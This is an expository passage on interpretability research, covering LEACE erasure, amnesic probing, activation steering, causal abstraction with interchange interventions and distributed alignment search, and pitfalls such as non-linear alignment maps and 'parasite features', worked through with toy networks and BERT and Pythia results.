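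*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated training with a formula. The formula is based on a theorem that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of Z. The log-loss behind usable information is convex. For a convex loss, the average loss over a set of predictions is never lower than the loss at their average, so a linear predictor can't do better than it would if each activation were replaced by the average for its class. If those averages are equal, that replacement gives every input the same prediction, which is a constant guess.

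Suppose Z is singular or plural. Let δ be the average plural activation minus the average singular one, μ the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary. When Σ is invertible, the LEACE edit comes to

h′ = h − δ [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The first bracket is a score for how plural h looks, and the edit moves h along δ until this score is zero. No other edit made of a linear map plus a constant achieves the guarantee with a smaller average squared change. LEACE removed 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

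The guarantee is narrower than the word "erasure" suggests. In toy network A, where h = (a, b) and Z is their XOR, the average activation is (½, ½) for both values of Z. LEACE therefore changes nothing, and a later layer that can compute XOR still has access to Z. Even a linear probe can still be right on three of the four inputs, because the guarantee applies to convex losses and accuracy is not one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that a linear score can still tend to rank one group above the other when their averages are equal. Ravfogel and colleagues add that information erased across a whole dataset may remain within a part of it. For instance, a classifier might still predict gender among nurses.

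*LEACE* conjectures that no general method can stop every non-linear probe from recovering Z without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, an activation could hold Z in encrypted form.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, compared how well a probe could predict a property with how much removing that property affected BERT's predictions. They used INLP to erase six properties, one at a time, from BERT's final layer, and had the model predict each word from the edited activation. The input included the word itself, so BERT was right 94 per cent of the time without any edit. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed. All figures in the table are percentages.

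| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe identified the start and end of phrases with accuracy far above the 59 per cent achieved by always guessing the most common label, but erasing this information did not harm the model's performance. Erasing grammatical relation, the property with the lowest probe accuracy, did the most damage. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage from erasure was 0.09. With only six properties, a correlation would need to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant, so the individual cases are more informative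 than the correlation.

In a version of the experiment where BERT had to fill in a hidden word, erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced its accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34 per cent. BERT predicted words such as "rotate" and "say" in place of "and" and "of". This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the model had been using parts of speech, because knowing the part of speech leaves few candidates for a hidden conjunction but thousands for a hidden noun.

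### Did losing Z do the damage?

Removing hundreds of directions from a 768-dimensional activation will harm a model whatever those directions represent. In the table, removing random directions did nearly as much damage as erasing grammatical relations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments with INLP and with gentler methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table gives BERT's word accuracy in per cent.

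| Property | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than erasure for two of the three properties, so those results don't show whether the model uses them. With LEACE, erasure did more damage than random removal every time, which supports the original conclusion that these properties matter. But the effects were much smaller with LEACE, where erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points, compared with 85 with INLP.

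The size of the effect still depends on the method. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed mean projection, which removes the directions between class averages without LEACE's adjustment for covariance. Mean projection lowered the model's accuracy more than LEACE did, to 79.5, 65.4 and 86.9 per cent for the same three properties, although probes were about as accurate after either method. The drop in the model's accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of how much it relies on a property.

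Even LEACE can produce activations that a network processes badly. *LEACE* describes "concept scrubbing", which erases a property at every layer in turn. Scrubbing parts of speech from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model raised its prediction loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte of text, while random removal raised it only to 0.63. A predictor that uses only token frequencies has a loss of 2.66. Losing part-of-speech information shouldn't by itself make a model worse than that, so the later layers were presumably receiving activations unlike any in training.

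Random directions also can't control for properties that are correlated with Z. Suppose an experimenter tests network B, which outputs a, on a dataset that happens to lack the input (1, 1). The remaining activations (a, Z) are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so a tends to be higher when Z is 1. To equalise the averages, LEACE has to change a as well:

a′ = a − ½(Z − ⅔)

B's outputs on the three inputs change from 0, 0 and 1 to ⅓, −⅙ and ⅚, even though B doesn't use Z. In an activation with many dimensions, a random direction would barely affect a, so B would pass the random control and be wrongly classified as using Z.

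Elazar and colleagues ran a second control, in which they gave the true value of Z back to the model and retrained its output layer. If performance recovers, they conclude that the loss of Z is enough to explain the damage. B would pass this control too, because a′ and Z together determine a exactly. The experimenter can avoid this problem by balancing the data to include all four inputs. Then a and Z are uncorrelated, and LEACE does not change a.

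### When removal does no damage

Ravichander and colleagues argue that a negative result can be more informative, because a model that performs just as well without a property doesn't need that property for the task. This seems right if the removal was complete. But a model can use something it doesn't need. For example, suppose a network has the activation (a, b, Z), where Z = a XOR b. Its next layer normally copies Z to the output, but computes a XOR b if the third number isn't 0 or 1. On all four inputs, LEACE changes only the third number, to ½. The output is still correct because the next layer then computes it from a and b.

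Later layers of BERT do seem to recover erased information. Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech tags from one layer at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. When they erased the tags from one of the first seven layers, accuracy in the later layers was only 6 to 13 percentage points below normal. After erasure from a layer further on, it was 17 to 46 points below. The later layers may have rebuilt the tags from non-linear traces or from activations that the edit left untouched. (The pattern was different when the word was hidden.)

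This makes it harder to find the layer where a property matters. *LEACE* reports that erasing parts of speech has little effect on BERT's predictions before layer 8 and the most effect at layer 11, and suggests that the causal effect is concentrated there. But if later layers can restore what was erased earlier, the early layers may matter more than this test indicates. Scrubbing every layer prevents the recovery of linear information, but it is a more drastic intervention.

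The model may also have used a property before the layer where it is erased. Elazar and colleagues suggest this may be why erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's final layer did no harm. Erasing them from certain middle layers did reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words, though only slightly for the start of a phrase. So the final-layer result shows that the final word-prediction step doesn't need phrase boundaries, but not whether the rest of the model uses them.

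### Steering along the probe's direction

Instead of removing Z, an experimenter can try to change its value. The simplest method, which Nanda and colleagues used on the Othello network, is to add a multiple of the probe's weight vector,

h′ = h + αw

where a positive α makes the activation look more plural to the probe and a negative α makes it look more singular. If the model uses this information, its verbs should change accordingly. That is a more specific prediction than a drop in performance, and general damage is less likely to produce it.

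Editing a model's activations can improve its accuracy. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations. The model became more accurate on sentences designed to test agreement, while its general performance hardly changed. It is hard to explain this improvement by supposing that the edit damaged other information in the model.

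Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared removal and steering on subject–verb agreement in BERT. They trained separate probes to check each edit, using data in which the number of the subject was independent of the number of the noun nearest the verb. An edit's completeness measures how fully it changes the property it targets, and its selectivity measures how little it changes other properties. (This is a different use of "selectivity" from Hewitt and Liang's.) Suppose an edit is meant to make the subject plural, and afterwards the checking probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. Completeness is then 0.9. If the edit also moves the probability that the nearest noun is plural from 0.8 to 0.6, it has made a quarter of the largest possible change, 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. The overall reliability score is the harmonic mean of the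 two:

2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / (0.9 + 0.75) = 0.82

All the steering methods were more reliable than both removal methods at every layer, though no method was reliable at all layers. The removal methods were INLP and a relative of it, so the comparison doesn't cover LEACE. More reliable edits also had larger effects on BERT's behaviour. This is encouraging, because unreliable edits might have had large effects just by damaging the model. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that a newer technique had perfect completeness and mostly higher reliability than earlier steering methods in tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. But these scores measure whether an edit changes what a probe can read, and the model may use something else.

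Successful steering shows that a direction can change the model's behaviour, but not that the model normally computes with it. Suppose network B had one extra rule: output 1 whenever the second number is above 2. On ordinary inputs that number is always 0 or 1, so the rule never applies and B ignores Z. An experimenter who pushed the number up to 3 would change the output and might conclude that B uses Z. Something similar happened in Pythia, where a feature gave a misleading result about the subject's number when Solinsky and Pakhomov forced it to a high value.

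Correlated properties cause the same problem for steering as for erasure. In the dataset without (1, 1), the difference between the average activations for Z = 1 and Z = 0 is (½, 1), so steering along it changes a and therefore B's output. Balanced data would help too. To avoid unnatural values, an experimenter can use only values the network produces, as interchange interventions do by copying values from a run on another input.

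## How does causal abstraction test for a representation?

Under causal abstraction, part of an activation represents Z if it plays the role in the network that Z plays in an algorithm the network carries out. This is a stricter test than erasure or steering, which can show that an activation affects the output, but many different variables could have some effect.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and a researcher suspects that it first computes x + y, stores the sum in one part of its activation, and then adds z. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, test guesses like this with an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input, called the base, while replacing the suspected part of the activation with its value on another input, called the source. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the algorithm's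 intermediate sum on the source is 9. Running the algorithm on the base with the intermediate sum set to 9 returns 9 + 3 = 12, instead of the usual 6. If the guess is right, the network should also output 12 under the interchange intervention.

One swap is weak evidence, because the network would also return 12 if that part of the activation held y + z (1 + 11 = 12). With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the network would return 12 if that part held x + y, but 15 if it held y + z. The researcher therefore has to try many pairs of inputs to rule out alternatives like this.

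The paper also describes an adding network that, like toy network B, stores a value with no effect on its output. One hidden unit holds x + y, but replacing that unit's value leaves the answer at 6.

### When does a network implement an algorithm?

The formal definition treats both algorithms and networks as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. An algorithm's variables are its inputs, intermediate results and output, while a network's are its neurons. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant and lets the rest of the model run as usual. In an interchange intervention, the constant is the value the variable takes when the model runs on another input.

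To compare the two models, the researcher assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of neurons. The groups can't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none. Each group also needs a function that translates its values into values of the algorithm's variable. Let τ be the translation of the network's whole state, and let ω(i) be the intervention on the algorithm that corresponds to intervention i on the network. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every i that has a counterpart,

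τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate the intervention and then carry it out on the algorithm. Mathematicians say that translating and intervening commute.

A network can meet this condition even if Z doesn't affect its output. Toy network B has the activation (a, Z) and outputs a, so it satisfies the definition for an algorithm that computes Z but doesn't use it. To show that a network uses Z, the researcher needs an algorithm whose output depends on Z, and some swaps that should change the output.

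### A network built by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through a small network for a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the question is whether the pairs are alike in being same or different. The answer is yes if both pairs match or both pairs differ, and no otherwise. If each object is 0 or 1, an obvious algorithm is:

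- B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, and 0 otherwise
- B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, and 0 otherwise
- C = 1 (yes) if B₁ = B₂, and 0 (no) otherwise

The network's first hidden layer has four units:

h = (max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄), max(0, x₄ − x₃))

The first two units add up to the absolute difference p = |x₁ − x₂|, and the other two add up to q = |x₃ − x₄|. The second hidden layer computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output unit combines these into

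y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

and the network's answer is yes if y = 0 and no if y is positive. When exactly one pair differs, y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is no. When both pairs match, or both differ, y = 0.

The paper prints the last two output weights as +0.99, but the example works only with −0.99. With plus signs, two differing pairs would give y = 1.98, and the network would wrongly output "no". The minus signs appear in a larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023).

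The proposed match assigns the first two hidden units to B₁, which is 1 when they are equal, and the other two units to B₂. Take (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base and (0, 1, 1, 1) as the source:

1. On the base, h = (0, 0, 1, 0). So p = 0, q = 1 and y = 0.01, and the network answers no.
2. On the source, h = (0, 1, 0, 0). So p = 1, q = 0 and y = 0.01, and it answers no again.
3. Copying the first two units from the source into the base gives h′ = (0, 1, 1, 0). Now p = 1 and q = 1, so y = max(0, 0 − 1.98) = 0, and the network answers yes.
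4. In the algorithm, the base gives B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, and the source gives B₁ = 0. Setting B₁ to 0 in the base run makes B₁ = B₂, so C = 1, which is also yes.

The answer was "no" on both original inputs, so the swap didn't just copy the source's answer. All the other swaps agree with the algorithm too. Swapping the first two units combines the source's p with the base's q, and for these inputs p is always 1 − B₁ and q is always 1 − B₂.

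The translation has to be limited to values the network actually produces. If an experimenter set both of the first two units to 5, their equality should mean that the first pair matches. But the next layer would add them and treat the pair as differing by 10. Swaps between real inputs never produce this pair of values.

The second hidden layer shows how this test differs from a probe. One of its units holds p, so a probe can read B₁ from it perfectly. Suppose we swap only that unit. If the base and source have the same p, nothing changes, so the network matches the algorithm. If they have different values of p, the algorithm's answer always flips, but the network's flips only when the base has p = 0 and q = 1. Over all pairs of inputs, the network matches the algorithm on ½ + ½ × ¼ = 62.5 per cent of swaps, compared with 100 per cent for the first layer. The unit affects the output, but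 not in the way B₁ does in the algorithm.

### Probes and swaps in BERT

Geiger and colleagues (2021) compared probes with interchange interventions in a version of BERT trained to judge logical relations between sentences. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". One algorithm for this task compares matching words in the two sentences, then combines the results into relations between phrases and then between the whole sentences. BERT was right on 88.5 per cent of test examples, compared with 46.3 per cent for an LSTM, an older type of network.

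One of the algorithm's variables is the relation between the objects of the two sentences, such as "odd idea" and "idea". To find where BERT might store it, the researchers tested many locations, each a layer and token position. At each location, they swapped the whole activation between every ordered pair of 1,000 examples, about a million swaps, and checked whether BERT's answer matched the algorithm's. They didn't expect a perfect match, so they looked for the largest set of examples in which the answers matched for every swap, in both directions. At least one swap in the set also had to change the algorithm's answer.

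They then trained linear probes to predict the same relation at the same locations. The probes found it nearly everywhere, and scoring them by selectivity instead of accuracy made no qualitative difference. The swaps identified only a few locations, the best of which was in the fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence's object. This is the clearest early case for a causal test, because both methods were applied to the same network, quantity and candidate locations.

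Selectivity added little to accuracy in this comparison. The control task gave each pair of phrases a random label, and there were so many possible pairs that the control probes did no better than chance. Subtracting their accuracy to get selectivity therefore lowered every location's score by about the same amount. Selectivity was more informative for relations between single nouns, verbs or adjectives, where the probes were nearly 100 per cent accurate at almost every location but selectivity was high only in the last few layers. For words like "every" and "not", selectivity was close to zero because a probe can easily memorise the labels of the few possible pairs.

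The experiment is weaker evidence that BERT implements the whole algorithm. The researchers tested each phrase relation separately, and the match held only on a subset of examples that they had selected because the swaps worked. They had trained BERT on labelled pairs of phrases as well as whole sentences, which makes it less surprising to find phrase relations inside the network. Without the phrase training, its test accuracy fell to 54.5 per cent.

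### Why trained networks need a rotation

The hand-built network gives each variable its own neurons. Nothing in gradient descent specifically favors this arrangement, and since the 1980s researchers have found that trained networks tend to spread information over overlapping sets of neurons. A test that swaps the values of individual neurons can therefore fail even when the network implements the algorithm.

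Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two neurons. The network takes two bits and should answer "true" only if both are 1:

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

answer "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

This gives the right answer on all four inputs. Now let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). If h₁ played the role of x₁, copying it from the source should make the answer "true". But h₁ + h₂ becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is "false". The problem is the choice of coordinates. Rotating the activation back by 20 degrees gives coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂. If we copy the first of these from the source and then undo the rotation, h₁ + h₂ becomes 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the answer is "true".

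A rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function that expresses an activation in new coordinates. The researcher matches some of these coordinates to the algorithm's variables, swaps their values, and applies the inverse to turn the result back into an activation the network can process.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the rotation from data:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates, k, that might hold the variable.
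2. Draw many pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to work out what the output should be after each swap.
3. Rotate both activations, copy the k chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay frozen.
5. Calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA.

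If k = 1 and the chosen coordinate runs along the unit vector q, the swap in step 3 is

h′ = h_base + [(h_source − h_base)·q] q

The score is

IIA = (number of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's) / (total number of swaps)

If the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the share of ordinary inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

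Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the task with two pairs of objects, using random vectors as the objects. The network solved the task perfectly. The table gives the best IIA they found in each layer for the algorithm that computes both B₁ and B₂. Guessing would give an IIA of about 0.5.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rotation (DAS) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
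| Search over groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Without a rotation, the researchers would have concluded that the network didn't implement the algorithm. They also tried an algorithm that stores the first object's identity and makes all the comparisons in the last step. This algorithm solves the task just as well, but DAS never scored above 0.55 with it, so DAS doesn't fit every algorithm that gives the right answers.

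These scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and come from the same data DAS used to learn the rotation. DAS could also raise IIA in networks with random weights when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, though not in small networks. A learned rotation can therefore pass the test even when the network hasn't learned the variable, much as a powerful probe can.

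A perfect score may also fail to show what a variable represents. In a second experiment, BERT judged pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for an algorithm with one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. The researchers then searched within the coordinates that seemed to hold the relation between the words, and found a smaller part that behaved like the identity of the first word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT seemed to be storing the two words rather than their relation. The original test couldn't detect this, because swapping both words also swaps their relation. In the same-or-different network, a similar search for the identity of the first object scored only 0.51, so that network does seem to have a variable for whether the pair matches.

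*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies DAS to Llama's reasoning about cyclic concepts and concludes that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition. Its version of DAS learns only the k directions to be swapped, rather than a full rotation.

### Does causal role determine content?

A researcher can copy a value from one run to another without knowing what the value means. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes another way to locate variables, similarly distinguishes an intervention "handle", which specifies where and how to change a network, from a map that assigns the algorithm's values to the network's states. To build such a map, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues run the network and the algorithm on the same inputs, and give each network state the value the algorithm's variable has on that input. If two inputs produce the same state but different values in the algorithm, the proposed match fails.

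Geiger, Harding and Icard use this connection to explain where representational content comes from. If x₃ and x₄ stand for two facial expressions, B₂ carries information about whether the expressions match, and later steps of the algorithm use that information. Setting B₂ to the wrong value produces the wrong answer, so B₂ can misrepresent the faces. They suggest that the hidden units matched to B₂ inherit its content. In the hand-built network, the third and fourth hidden units together represent whether the two expressions match, because they have the causes and effects that B₂ has in the algorithm. It is harder to settle whether a network that only roughly matches the algorithm can misrepresent anything.

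This account assumes that the inputs and outputs already have meanings. It explains how a variable between them could come to mean something, but not why x₃ stands for a facial expression.

The account also depends on which alignment maps, or "translations", we allow. The paper describes a circuit with two internal variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, so D₁ does nothing. No variable in this circuit is reserved for whether the second pair matches. But we can recover that information by checking whether D₁ and D₂ are equal, so the map

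(D₁, D₂) → (D₁, 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise)

turns the circuit's variables into B₁ and B₂. The map is also invertible.

With the same base and source as before, the circuit has (D₁, D₂) = (1, 0) on the base (1, 1, 1, 0), and the map turns this into (B₁, B₂) = (1, 0). On the source (0, 1, 1, 1), the circuit has (0, 0), which the map turns into (0, 1). Copying B₁ from the source into the base gives (0, 0), and the inverse map turns this into (D₁, D₂) = (0, 1). The output is now 1, which matches the algorithm's. The circuit would get a perfect IIA, but only because the inverse map calculated the new answer and put it in D₂, which the circuit copies to its output. No linear map could do this, because checking whether two bits are equal is a version of XOR. The problem is much worse when the maps are unrestricted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*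 that, under fairly mild assumptions, such maps can match any network to any algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since an experimenter can use the map to control the circuit. But they argue that not every such match is a good explanation. A good explanation should help us predict what the system will do with new inputs. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by computing B₁ and B₂, we would expect the child to manage shapes and arrows too, as long as they can tell whether two arrows point the same way. An alignment map that has little to do with how the system works gives us no reason to expect the system to generalize like this.

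They partly defend linear maps on the same ground. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on new variants of a task. They also knew of no pretrained language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear representation, although there is an example in small recurrent networks. They expect the right limits on alignment maps to differ by type of system and task. If so, whether a particular activation represents Z will partly depend on a choice of limits that can't be made from the results of the swaps alone.

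## Can causal abstraction find representations that are not there?

If alignment maps can be as complicated as we like, causal abstraction will find any representation we look for. Sutter and colleagues make this precise in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that for any algorithm, and nearly any network that solves the same task, some alignment map gives a perfect IIA. The proof needs five assumptions:

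1. The possible inputs are countable. Finite strings of text qualify, and so do digital images.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations. This is injectivity, which transformers almost surely have.
3. For each layer and each possible answer, some activation at that layer makes the network give that answer, without a tie.
4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
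5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

None of these concerns how the network gets its answers.

### A map that does the algorithm's work

Take again a network that adds three digits, x, y and z, by computing either x + y or y + z first. The following recipe, a small case of the construction in the proof, matches the network to either algorithm:

1. Re-express each activation so that every coordinate, taken alone, identifies the whole input. The input (1, 2, 3) might become (123, 123), and (4, 5, 9) might become (459, 459). Injectivity makes this possible.
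2. Let the first coordinate stand for the algorithm's intermediate sum. It does determine that sum, because it determines everything about the input.
3. Copy the first coordinate from the source (4, 5, 9) into the base (1, 2, 3). This gives (459, 123), which no ordinary input produces, so the inverse map can send it to any activation that no input already uses.
4. If the algorithm computes x + y first, its answer after the swap is 9 + 3 = 12. Choose an unused activation from which the network answers 12.
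5. If the algorithm computes y + z first, its answer is 1 + 14 = 15. Choose an unused activation from which the network answers 15.

A suitable activation always exists. If an activation leads to the answer 12 without a tie, so does every activation close enough to it. There are uncountably many of these, and ordinary inputs use only countably many, so some are always left unused. The map does all the algorithm's arithmetic, and the network only turns the chosen activation into an answer.

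This construction packs a whole input into a single real number with infinitely many digits, which a 16-bit number usually can't hold. The proof also doesn't establish whether training could find such a map. So the practical question is how closely a map learned from data can approximate it.

### Random networks that pass the test

Sutter and colleagues first repeated the same-or-different experiment with two pairs of objects. They compared three kinds of alignment map: one that keeps the original neurons, a linear one, and a non-linear one built from a reversible neural network. With linear maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original study. With the non-linear map, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The drop therefore depends on the kind of map used, and a researcher who used only linear maps might conclude from it that the network holds the two equality variables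 early on and then loses them.

They then tested networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most complex map still reached an IIA above 80 per cent in the first layer. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached a similar IIA.

The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The prompt introduces two people and has one give something to the other, as in "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names, and uses it to choose between them.

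Only the two larger models learned this task, but with the non-linear map, IIA was 100 per cent for randomly initialised models of every size. After full training, IIA was lower for the two small models, perhaps because their activations had bunched together in a way that made information harder for the map to extract.

These results go beyond the theorem, because a random network violates the fifth assumption. Swapping between an input and itself changes nothing, whatever the map, so a network that can't do the task would still fail on such pairs. Its perfect score must come from pairs of different inputs, where the map can supply the answer. Comparing IIA with the network's ordinary accuracy reveals this, but only when the network can't solve the task.

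The largest model began to do the task only around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA at every step, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA later. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the linear maps measured what the model had learned and the non-linear ones did not, but they say they can't justify this formally. They also point out that the linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so even the linear maps may have learned part of the task.

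### Which maps should count?

The "non-linear representation dilemma" is that a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, while one who allows any map will find any variable they look for, whether or not the network represents it. Choosing a map between these extremes means trading its complexity against its accuracy, and there is no agreed way to do that.

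Philosophers have faced a version of this problem since the 1960s. As Geiger and colleagues recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, an early proposal was that a physical system performs a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states in a way that preserves the transitions between them. "Triviality arguments" convinced many people that this condition was too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers responded by requiring the system to have distinct parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Causal abstraction is a more exact version of that requirement, and the theorem shows that it is still too weak if the mapping is unrestricted. On Geiger and colleagues' account, what a state represents depends on which algorithm the system implements, so if a network implements every algorithm for its task, its activations represent every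 variable in those algorithms.

Sutter and colleagues think that researchers never settled a similar dispute over probe complexity. Tiago Pimentel, one of those colleagues, had earlier advised using the best available probe. That advice doesn't help in choosing an alignment map, because the best map always fits perfectly.

Alignment maps can also mislead in a way that probes can't. A probe only reads the activation, so it can't find information that isn't there. An alignment map also changes the activation and writes it back, so it can compute an answer that the network never would have, then write an activation that makes the network output that answer.

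One response is to allow only linear maps. The recipe for adding digits then fails, because no linear map can look up (459, 123) in a table. Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction when there is independent reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly, but they would decide case by case.

The other response is to require that the map generalise to new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that a learned map will generalise. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. In the task with names, they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and IIA on the new names was low. Someone who took the earlier scores as evidence of a variable for name order would have expected the map to work for any names.

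Ordinary held-out data didn't reveal this problem. The maps that scored 100 per cent on random networks were tested on new examples, but those examples used names from the training data. The test inputs therefore have to differ from the training inputs in a way that would make a lookup table fail but not the algorithm.

Requiring the map to be linear and to work on new inputs makes the claim that a network represents Z informative again, since a network can now fail the test. But a network that meets both requirements can still pass for the wrong reasons.

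### The subspace illusion

Makelov and colleagues described the best-known linear case in 2023. It requires two directions in the activation. The first varies with Z but does not affect later computation. The second, called dormant, hardly varies on ordinary inputs, but changing it would change the output.

For example, let the activation be (d, s), where d is −1 or 1 depending on Z and s is 0 on every ordinary input. The network ignores d, and its output changes if s rises above ½. Copying d from one input to another does nothing, because the network doesn't read it. Copying s does nothing either, because it is always 0. But suppose we swap along the direction halfway between them, q = (1, 1)/√2. With (−1, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the swap gives

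(−1, 0) + [(2, 0)·q] q = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Now s is 1, so the output changes. The swap switched on s because of the difference in d. An experimenter who saw only the result might conclude that the network stores Z along q and uses it.

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion because the intervention relies on a direction in the "null space" of the later layers, meaning that the rest of the network ignores it. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that relying on the null space isn't necessarily a fault. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop causal abstraction, is an author of both papers.

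A small example supports the reply. Suppose a network writes Z into both numbers of an activation, giving (Z, Z), and the next layer reads only the first. The activation again varies with Z along the direction (1, 1)/√2, which is partly in the null space because nothing reads the second number. The network still stores Z along this direction and uses it, so a rule that rejected every intervention involving the null space would wrongly reject an intervention along this direction. There is no reason to expect real networks to write variables only in directions that every later layer reads in full.

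The reply is less convincing for the dormant case. In (Z, Z), the number that the next layer reads already varies with Z on ordinary inputs, whereas in (d, s) it doesn't vary with Z until an experimenter intervenes. So the two cases do differ, but not in whether the null space is involved.

### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, published in November 2026, Sutter and colleagues say the difference is whether the two directions are related in the network's normal computation. They imagine taking a language model that handles verb agreement correctly and adding one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no connections to later layers, so the model behaves exactly as before. Someone then proposes the silly hypothesis that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

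Write the relevant part of the activation as (g, n). The added neuron g is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the model never reads it. The other number, n, controls the verb, which is plural if n is above 0 and singular if it is below. Both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" have singular subjects, so let n be −0.5 for both. Take the sentence about the man as the base and the one about the woman as the source, and swap along the 45-degree direction q = (1, 1)/√2:

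(−1, −0.5) + [(2, 0)·q] q = (−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

Since n is now above 0, the model assigns a plural verb a higher probability than a singular one. A difference in gender has changed the verb's number, even though the model never uses gender to choose it. Sutter and colleagues call such a false variable a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, with a steering direction, which controls the output.

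The model routinely uses n for sentences with plural subjects, so it isn't dormant, unlike in Makelov and colleagues' case. The discriminative direction can also be useful, since a real model may well need the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she" later.

### Why more flexible linear maps make this easier

With a rotation, an interchange intervention along one coordinate reads and writes in the same direction. This limits how much damage it can do. If two inputs differ only in g, by an amount Δ, the 45-degree swap changes n by Δ/2, and no other angle changes it by more. A general invertible linear map can read in one direction, r, and write in another, w:

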